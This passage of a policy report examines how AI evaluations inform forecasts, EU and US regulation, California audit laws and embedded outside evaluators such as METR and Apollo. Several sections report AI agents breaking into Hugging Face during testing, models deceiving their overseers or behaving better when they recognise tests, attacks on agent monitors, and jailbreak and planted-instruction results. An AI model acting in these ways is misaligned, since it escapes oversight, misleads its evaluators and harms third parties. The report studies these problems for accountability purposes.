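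Forecasters who want to predict AI's effects need more than benchmarks, because they can't infer from a score of 100% on a test when AI will be able to do a whole job. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

The forecasters who wrote the update all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029. The influence of an evaluation result is much clearer here than it is for investors, because the forecasters explained what changed their minds.

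A forecast like this depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. Suppose a forecaster thinks that four years of research remain at the normal pace. If AI doubles the pace, the work will take two years, but if AI makes it 1.5 times as fast, the work will take two years and eight months. The work would take less time if the speed-up grew as models improved.

The forecast also depends on how much of the work speeds up. If AI doubles the pace of half the research and leaves the other half unchanged, the four years shrink only to three. An estimate based on easily measured tasks could make the forecast too short if progress also depends on slower work, such as choosing what to study or waiting for large experiments to finish.

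## How do governments use evaluation results?

Governments use evaluation to decide which models a law covers and to choose AI for their own offices. They also make developers test their models, and they check models themselves. The European Union imposes the most detailed legal duties. The British and American governments rely mostly on developers' cooperation, while some American states have begun to regulate outside audits. Much of this is too recent to judge, because several important deadlines fall between the end of 2026 and 2029.

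### Two measurements in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of serious and widespread harm that comes with the most capable models. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model after considering factors such as its benchmark results, autonomy and number of users.

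Evaluation can show whether a model is this capable, but the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate the number of operations without testing the model, because training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each training token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would need 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold, though the two models would probably perform almost identically. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and could use test results to support that argument.

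Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, to find and reduce those risks. Lawyers and engineers also call the assessment used to classify a model "model evaluation", but that assessment measures the model's capabilities rather than its risks.

| | Article 51 | Article 55 |
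|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this model as capable as the best ones? | What serious harm could it cause, and how can the developer prevent that? |
| Point of comparison | other models | an account of how the harm could happen |
| Most useful result | performance across many tasks | the worst behaviour that testers can find |
| Effect of adding a good misuse filter | none, because the model is as capable as before | lower risk |
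| What follows | the extra duties apply, or they don't | the developer changes the model or its safeguards |

Suppose Model A scores 90% on a broad set of benchmarks, close to the best model's 91%, but gives no useful help with dangerous pathogens. Model B scores 70%, but its developer trained it on a lot of biology and it can help a novice grow a virus. An evaluation under Article 51 would identify A rather than B, even though B is more dangerous. Unless B passed the computing threshold or the Commission designated it, its developer would have no duty under Article 55 to look for this danger.

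The two articles also give developers different incentives. Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but under Article 51 a developer hoping to avoid the extra duties would prefer a low one. The amount of computing is harder to understate, which is a reasonable argument for the threshold. But better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same computing, so a fixed threshold becomes a poorer guide to capability each year.

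### The Code of Practice and enforcement

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, specifies much of what Article 55 leaves open. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign have to show compliance another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, developers assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation.

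Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026). Suppose a model fails a hacking test. The result lacks internal validity if the model failed only because its command line was broken. It lacks external validity if real attackers would have better tools, and it isn't reproducible if another team can't rerun the test and get a similar result. Under the Code, developers should also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for an evaluator and can't find one.

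These requirements exceed what published evaluations usually report, since Reuel and colleagues found that almost all public records lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. But developers can give regulators details that they don't publish, so the public record may understate how well they comply.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before the duties began into compliance. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early December 2026 it had held these powers for only four months, too short to show how strictly it will interpret a phrase like "state of the art".

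### Governments that run their own tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, both test advanced models. They depend largely on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, has published fewer tests but has the legal power to require developers to give it access.

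A government can test an openly released model without the developer's permission. CAISI did this with three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, and the best American model did better on almost all of them. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

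The result about planted instructions is more useful to a buyer, because instructions planted in outside email could cause an office to lose data if its agent reads that email. The jailbreaking result matters less than it seems to, because anyone who downloads a model's parameters can train it to stop refusing. A different jailbreaking technique might also have produced a smaller gap.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, used CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But parts of his department had already banned DeepSeek from government devices that March, six months before CAISI published its results, so the evaluation couldn't have caused those bans, though it could support them. CAISI's assignment was also political, since the administration had asked it to assess Chinese models. That is a good reason for someone outside the US government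 to repeat the tests, though it doesn't mean the scores are wrong.

### A network that dropped "safety" from its name

Government testers also formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as its coordinator. *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* (Werner, 2025) describes a move from broad and sometimes ambiguous ideas of "AI safety" to the technical work of measuring and testing models.

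The change was also in line with the politics of two leading members. Britain's institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the American institute had dropped "Safety" from its name in June. A narrower aim may have been easier for ten members to accept, because governments can agree on how to run a test without agreeing on which risks to regulate.

Members met in San Diego that December to compare their methods. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, report each evaluation separately, and check whether safeguards work in different languages. It also lists five open questions, including whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to harm.

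In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, which is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Write down the purpose of the test and exactly which ability it should measure.
2. Survey the available benchmarks, read some of their questions, and avoid any that are saturated.
3. Split the questions into a handful for trying things out, a larger set for improving the prompts and settings, and a final set for the reported score.
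4. Start with small runs to catch mistakes, then run the full test and keep complete logs.
5. Read transcripts for cheating, unexpected refusals and signs that the model recognised the test.
6. If a program or another model did the scoring, compare a sample of its grades with human ones.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that improving prompts on the same questions that produce the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions to improve the prompts and the other 20–30% for the final score. Scoring on fewer questions makes the result less precise. If a model scores 86% on 500 questions, an 80–20 split leaves 100 for the final score and raises the standard error from 1.6 to about 3.5 percentage points. The network notes that the number of questions matters more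 than the share.

The guidance leaves out red teaming, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people do something. Governments worried about severe harm probably need those tests most, and Article 55 specifically requires adversarial testing. The ten members' shared guidance covers the easiest kind of evaluation to standardise, but not yet the kinds their own laws may depend on. They plan to pay particular attention to agents next.

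Three members published separate posts on some of the open questions, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises:

- Singapore's institute considered how to test a whole system instead of just a model. It discusses building realistic test environments and measuring how a system reached a result as well as the result itself.
- Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, while withholding details such as dangerous datasets and working jailbreaks.
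- France's advised evaluators with little money to begin with the decision they want to inform, ask which results would change it, and try a cheap test before an expensive one.

The guidance also leaves unclear whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice, and how to measure a model's awareness of being tested when the model doesn't mention it.

### The White House Accord

American federal policy relies mainly on voluntary commitments from companies. President Trump and leading companies signed a set of these, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

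Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies therefore have to choose auditors a month before the standards are due. This may not matter much if auditors spend that month getting organised, but a company could hire a firm that turns out to lack the skills the standards require. An audit of internal controls can also be quite different from a model evaluation. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every test in its policy, had the right people approve the results and kept good records, without finding out whether the tests could detect a dangerous ability.

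A June executive order promised another federal scheme, for voluntary assessments. In September, MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported that the administration was facing criticism for keeping the details private. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require outside audits of the most advanced developers and override many state rules on the subject, but it had not advanced by September.

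### California's two laws

In July 2026, Illinois passed the first state law requiring outside audits of large frontier developers. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that instead address who may carry out audits. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes policymakers increasingly turning to evaluators, who audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that make them.

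SB 813 creates an official status, "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish application requirements and criteria. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, its methods and its independence from the companies it assesses. A verification organization may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Each year, the organization must report its methods and any changes in its funding to the state.

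SB 813 is weaker than some descriptions suggest. It sets a January 2028 deadline for the rules but no date for designating the first organization, although The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that the state must certify organizations by then. The law also states that no developer has to hire a verification organization or undergo an audit to operate in California.

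CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records the bill's successive versions. Under an early draft, if a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. This would have given developers a reason to volunteer for certification. Under the enacted law, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This seems wise while the tests are weak, but it leaves developers with less reason to pay for an audit that nobody requires. Their customers, their insurers or another state's law might give them a reason instead.

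The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Covered audits examine the controls and processes that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so the rule wouldn't necessarily apply to a laboratory that only measures what a model can do. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry.

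Legislators also loosened a rule that, in an earlier draft, barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The enacted version bars them only from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit. An auditor who hopes to be hired soon afterward could still be tempted to go easy on the company, although the law also bans audits by anyone whose interests would impair their objectivity.

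Newsom soon wanted to go further. Having rejected a tougher bill, the governor issued an executive order in September that told agencies to fast-track both laws and convened four outside experts. They included Gillian Hadfield, who studies the design of legal systems for technology, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. The state released the resulting report on 18 November. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that:

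- the state, and not the companies, should set baseline standards
- companies should undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment
- the state should be able to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model
- the state should have the power to cap AI systems' design of their own successors

Mandatory testing would make SB 813's optional auditors a compulsory part of AI development. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. These recommendations need new legislation. Newsom leaves office in January, but governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on them, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

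### Testing what governments buy

Governments are large customers, and they can require tests through purchasing rules without regulating the whole market. In an April 2025 memorandum, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency that can't examine the model directly can send it questions and study the answers, or give the seller test data and ask for the results. A companion memorandum on purchasing asked for contracts that let agencies keep evaluating a system after they buy it.

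An agency buying AI software has to test it under realistic conditions because the seller's figures can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose a seller tests software for detecting fraudulent benefit claims on 500 fraudulent claims and 500 honest ones. The software flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones, so about 95% of its flags are right (450 of 475). The agency, however, receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 1% are fraudulent. At the same error rates, the software would flag 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, and only about 15% of its flags would be right. An agency that relied on the seller's 95% might stop thousands of legitimate payments.

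Purchasing rules can also require qualities that are hard to measure. In December 2025 the budget office told agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A tester can check whether a model gets a date right, but neutrality is harder to test because it could mean giving both sides equal space, refusing to take a side, or following the evidence even when it favours one of them. A model could pass a test based on one definition and fail one based on another, so the agency has to choose a definition before a score can mean much.

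### Should the law wait for better tests?

Business groups argue that lawmakers are moving too fast. BSA, a software trade association, told MLex that standards are still developing and that California should build on national and international work instead of creating a separate system. At a hearing summarised by Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because there were no objective standards for judging an auditor's work. It warned that a registry without such standards would "breed distrust". The worry is that people will take registration as a sign of quality when it shows only that an auditor filled in a form and paid a fee.

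Supporters reply that requiring audits creates demand for them, which improves the tests. When developers have to pay for audits, firms hire and train auditors, and regulators see enough reports to learn which methods find problems. At the same hearing, the head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported AB 1405, compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses depend on. Car safety offers some support for the claim that requirements improve tests, since many of the tests that regulators now use came after the first safety laws.

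Demand for audits doesn't necessarily make them better. Suppose a developer with an unsafe model privately hires five auditors, each with an independent 20% chance of passing it. The developer has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.8⁵) and can publish only that result. Requiring developers to disclose every audit would remove this advantage. Demand is therefore more likely to improve audits if regulators can see the failures as well as the passes.

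The objection is strongest against laws that give a lot of weight to passing an evaluation, as the early draft of SB 813 did, and much weaker against rules that require developers to keep records and give evaluators access. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the laws in Illinois and California, though OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement with consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. Illinois may provide the first evidence of whether demand improves the tests, because it has decided to require audits while California is still settling who is qualified to do them.

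## Who are the outside evaluators, and how independent are they?

The best-known outside evaluators are small non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, and large consultancies began to join them in 2026. AI companies don't own these non-profits and generally can't veto their reports. But each company chooses its evaluators, decides what they can see and can end the arrangement, so an evaluator's independence depends largely on terms that the company accepted voluntarily.

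### From testing models to examining companies

In early 2023 OpenAI let a small team called ARC Evals test GPT-4 before releasing it. The team, then part of a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center, checked whether the model could acquire money and computing power, copy itself to other machines and avoid shutdown. The model was bad at these tasks, but the team had tested only early versions and could not train the model further to draw out hidden abilities. Later that year the team became METR, a separate non-profit.

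Apollo Research also started in 2023. Apollo Research (2024) described its speciality as "deceptively aligned" AI, meaning a model that appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. For the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, Apollo showed that a language model under pressure could deceive the people it was working for. SecureBio, another non-profit, specialises in biological risks.

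For several years these organisations mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Some outside testers got less than a week, while a few got more than 20 working days. *Evaluation Awareness*, a 2026 analysis by the think tank IAPS, argued that METR, Apollo and the US government's testing centre still lacked the time and access they needed for rigorous tests.

METR gradually expanded from evaluating models to also evaluating the companies that build them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe, and published METR's review alongside the report. A reviewer of such a report has to judge the company's reasoning as well as its test results, because a developer can measure a model accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion.

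In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR examined whether AI agents that the companies used internally might start operating outside the companies' control. Around the same time, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

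### Who pays for the work

METR has about 35 employees, according to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a critical newsletter post. It takes no cash from AI companies for its evaluations but accepts free use of their models for research. Its recent funding includes $10 million through a programme at RAND.

Miles Brundage, who had spent seven years at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to study how AI audits should work and to persuade people to demand them. AVERI does no audits itself. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors include current and former employees of AI companies (but no executives) and an AI insurer that wants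 auditors to check compliance with the insurer's own standards.

Brundage and more than 30 others proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 resembles the outside testing that companies already buy, in which testers have limited access. Level 4 assurance would be reliable enough for countries to base a treaty on.

The consultancies have far more money than organizations such as AVERI. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*). Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes red teaming and testing safeguards. If Anthropic spreads its share evenly, it will spend at least $200 million a year, about 30 times AVERI's planned budget.

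Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, said in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many evaluations consider only performance. They may not measure, for example, how often a model writes insecure software or how much its answers vary.

| Organisation | Role | Size or money on record |
|---|---|---|
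| METR | tests models and reviews companies' safety claims | about 35 staff; takes no cash from AI companies |
| AVERI | researches and promotes audits | $7.5 million raised by January 2026; budget for 14 staff |
| Transluce | non-profit that studies model behaviour | unpaid for its pilot at OpenAI |
| Accenture | evaluates Anthropic's models | expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years |
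| Booz Allen | evaluates AI systems for clients | clients pay |

Each way of funding outside evaluators has a drawback. A non-profit that refuses company money depends on a few donors and may stay small. A consultancy can hire quickly, but it may also hope to sell other services to the company it evaluates, or to help customers adopt that company's models. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

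### Why evaluators want to work inside the companies

An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but has continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published in September, gives three reasons why testing the final version of a model isn't enough:

1. Some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using the model internally, long before release. A model might sabotage the training of its successor, for instance.
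2. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An evaluator who only has the model can't tell whether the company monitors every agent it runs or what it does when a monitor raises an alarm.
3. Models can recognise tests and may behave better in them.

The Hugging Face break-in is an example of the first problem. OpenAI's agents broke in during a test early in development, so a careful outside test of the released model would have come too late to prevent it.

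The third reason is a little less straightforward, because a model can also recognise tests run by an evaluator embedded in the company. But that evaluator may be able to compare the model's behaviour in tests with the developer's records of real use.

Companies may have their own reasons to give evaluators inside access. A developer might want to convince the public that its training is safe without publishing details that rivals could copy. Apollo Research points out that an independent organisation can examine the secret material and publish only a conclusion. It can also study several developers' models and build up expertise in deception that no single developer needs for its products. The published conclusion will only convince readers who trust the evaluator, because they can't check the secret material themselves.

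### What the companies promised and what they gave

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that governments sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access on 12 September, and the heads of other AI companies expressed support.

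Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR employees received Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

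METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions in categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

OpenAI took a different approach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, describes a document from September in which the company named four areas for outsiders to examine. It expected different assessors to take on different parts, and wanted time to fix problems before they published. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with its own assignment:

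- Apollo is assessing whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether models try to do so in tests or internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
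- Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, is helping to monitor and debug training. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings, though it will also publish some.

The meaning of "embedded" can vary a lot, as the published terms for three of the evaluators show. Apollo Research's terms come partly from its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

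| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | four months | six weeks |
| Material | roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams use | selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Conversations with staff | encouraged | mainly with pre-approved staff | not covered in the announced terms |
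| Limits on publication | redactions in set categories | redactions; extra conditions on what staff say | redactions; nothing about models that OpenAI only uses internally |

Anthropic's terms match Amodei's pledge fairly closely, though most of what is known about them comes from Anthropic. OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

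NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that none of the four organisations could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seemed able to talk to employees at all. Von Arx thinks these conversations matter because employees can point out what evaluators are missing.

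Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor failed for three days in October. If Apollo has the monitor's logs, it can check them and report the failure. If it doesn't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it gives OpenAI considerable control over evidence that exists only in employees' memories.

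OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI fired in October, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak is in dispute with OpenAI, but he knows the work first-hand because he was its technical contact for two outside evaluators.

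Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, takes a view between these two, praising the choice of evaluators but saying the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. That seems right. OpenAI is letting outsiders examine unreleased models and the raw reasoning of some models, which is more access than most evaluators have had before. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

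### Conditions for a credible evaluation

On 18 September, between the companies' promises and their agreements, more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum publishes a standard for evaluators' working conditions, called AEF-1, which METR, Transluce and SecureBio had begun to use. The signatories, who included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, asked for five things:

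- **Independence.** AI companies shouldn't own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. The evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
- **Several evaluators.** Companies should use organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- **Openness.** Evaluators should publish their methods, their findings, the access they had and the terms they worked under. They should also be able to go straight to the company's board. The process of redacting a report should have a time limit and protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
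- **Protection from retaliation.** An unflattering report shouldn't lead to a lawsuit or the loss of the evaluator's funding.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what the company's senior risk staff see, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Many of the signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, so they would benefit if companies had to hire more outside evaluators. But most of the conditions would make it harder for a company to control the evaluations, and some would exclude firms that might otherwise compete for the work.

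The new agreements meet some of these conditions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, and its ban on publishing results about internal-only models looks broader than the redactions the signatories would accept.

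The rule against other significant business could be a problem for Accenture, because it helps companies adopt AI and may do other work with Anthropic. It could also be a problem for Goodfire. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks like ordinary contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which at least suggests it values its independence.

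Using several evaluators helps most when they think differently. Suppose each has a 40% chance of missing a particular fault. If three work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 6.4% (0.4³). If they trained together and use the same methods, they may miss the same faults, so the chance could be close to 40%.

### Friends, staff and authority

Outside evaluators often know people who work at the AI companies they evaluate. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. Critics also point to the groups' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.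 METR says he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

Gyges argues more broadly that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Readers can use METR's disclosure to allow for possible bias, but they can't tell from it how large any bias is.

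The financial argument against METR's independence is weaker. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI non-profits whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, paid for the RAND programme that gave METR $10 million. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. Even if that is true, it wouldn't show that anyone tried to influence METR's findings. Still, refusing money from AI companies doesn't remove every financial connection to them.

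METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. But one critical review can't show whether METR would be equally frank about something much more damaging to Anthropic, such as a reason to delay a major release.

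Staffing is a more concrete problem. METR has six people at Anthropic, a company with thousands of employees, and those six are about a sixth of METR's workforce. Sending six people to each of the six companies that agreed to outside auditors under the White House Accord would take 36 people, more than METR employs. One organisation doesn't have to cover every company, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but these firms may have to hire from the same small group of experts.

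AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at leading AI companies are well suited to testing their models. Kahn reports that few people have both the technical and the governance knowledge an auditor needs, and that AI companies often tempt them away with lucrative offers. A strict ban on personal ties could therefore exclude many of the people best able to find faults. Brundage suggests building teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity companies, non-profits and universities, which would dilute the social ties and fill gaps in expertise. OpenAI's rules for assessors also include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

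More staff wouldn't give evaluators any authority over the companies. A bank supervisor works for the government and has legal powers over the bank, while METR can only publish reports, which Anthropic can ignore. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes. The White House Accord is voluntary and California's new laws don't require audits, so neither would prevent this. Gyges is right that Amodei's comparison with banking overstates what an embedded evaluator can do, but the arrangement could still be useful because people outside the company may act on what METR publishes.

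### When access doesn't produce evidence

Evaluators could also see a great deal inside a company and still learn little that anyone can use, a worry stated in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

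Suppose six evaluators spend four months checking whether a company's agents ever tried to evade its controls, and the company gives them all 10 million transcripts of the agents' work. If each evaluator reads 50 transcripts a day for 85 working days, they will read 25,500 in total, or about a quarter of 1%. If they choose transcripts at random and find no attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 8,500 at the 95% confidence level, or nearly 1,200 attempts in the full set. The evaluators could have software search the rest, but their conclusion would then depend on how well the software recognises an attempt that an agent was trying to hide.

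In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI risk in ways the science can't yet support. A financial auditor checks accounts against established rules, but AI companies don't usually make standard claims about risk that could be checked this way. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model that scores well on alignment tests may just have learned during training how to pass them.

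OpenAI's September document partly answers the first of these complaints. It defines a safety claim as a specific statement that evidence can test, along with its assumptions and limits. One such claim in Apollo's assignment is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear attempt would disprove this claim, but the transcript example shows how hard it would be to confirm.

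Readers also need to see enough evidence to judge the evaluator's reasoning. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra thinks the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements like these, because other researchers can't find mistakes in reasoning they haven't seen.

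## Do evaluation results change what is decided?

Evaluation results sometimes change what AI companies do, and the clearest cases involve a specific flaw that the company could fix quickly. But companies have published no sign of acting on most of the serious problems that outsiders have reported. They may be fixing some of these without saying so, and nobody seems to have measured how often.

### What companies did about 179 findings

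The main evidence is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study by Stephen Casper and three co-authors that Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. They gathered 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and looked for public evidence that a company or a government had acted on the findings.

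| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse results about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Met criteria for significant risk, set in advance | 179 |
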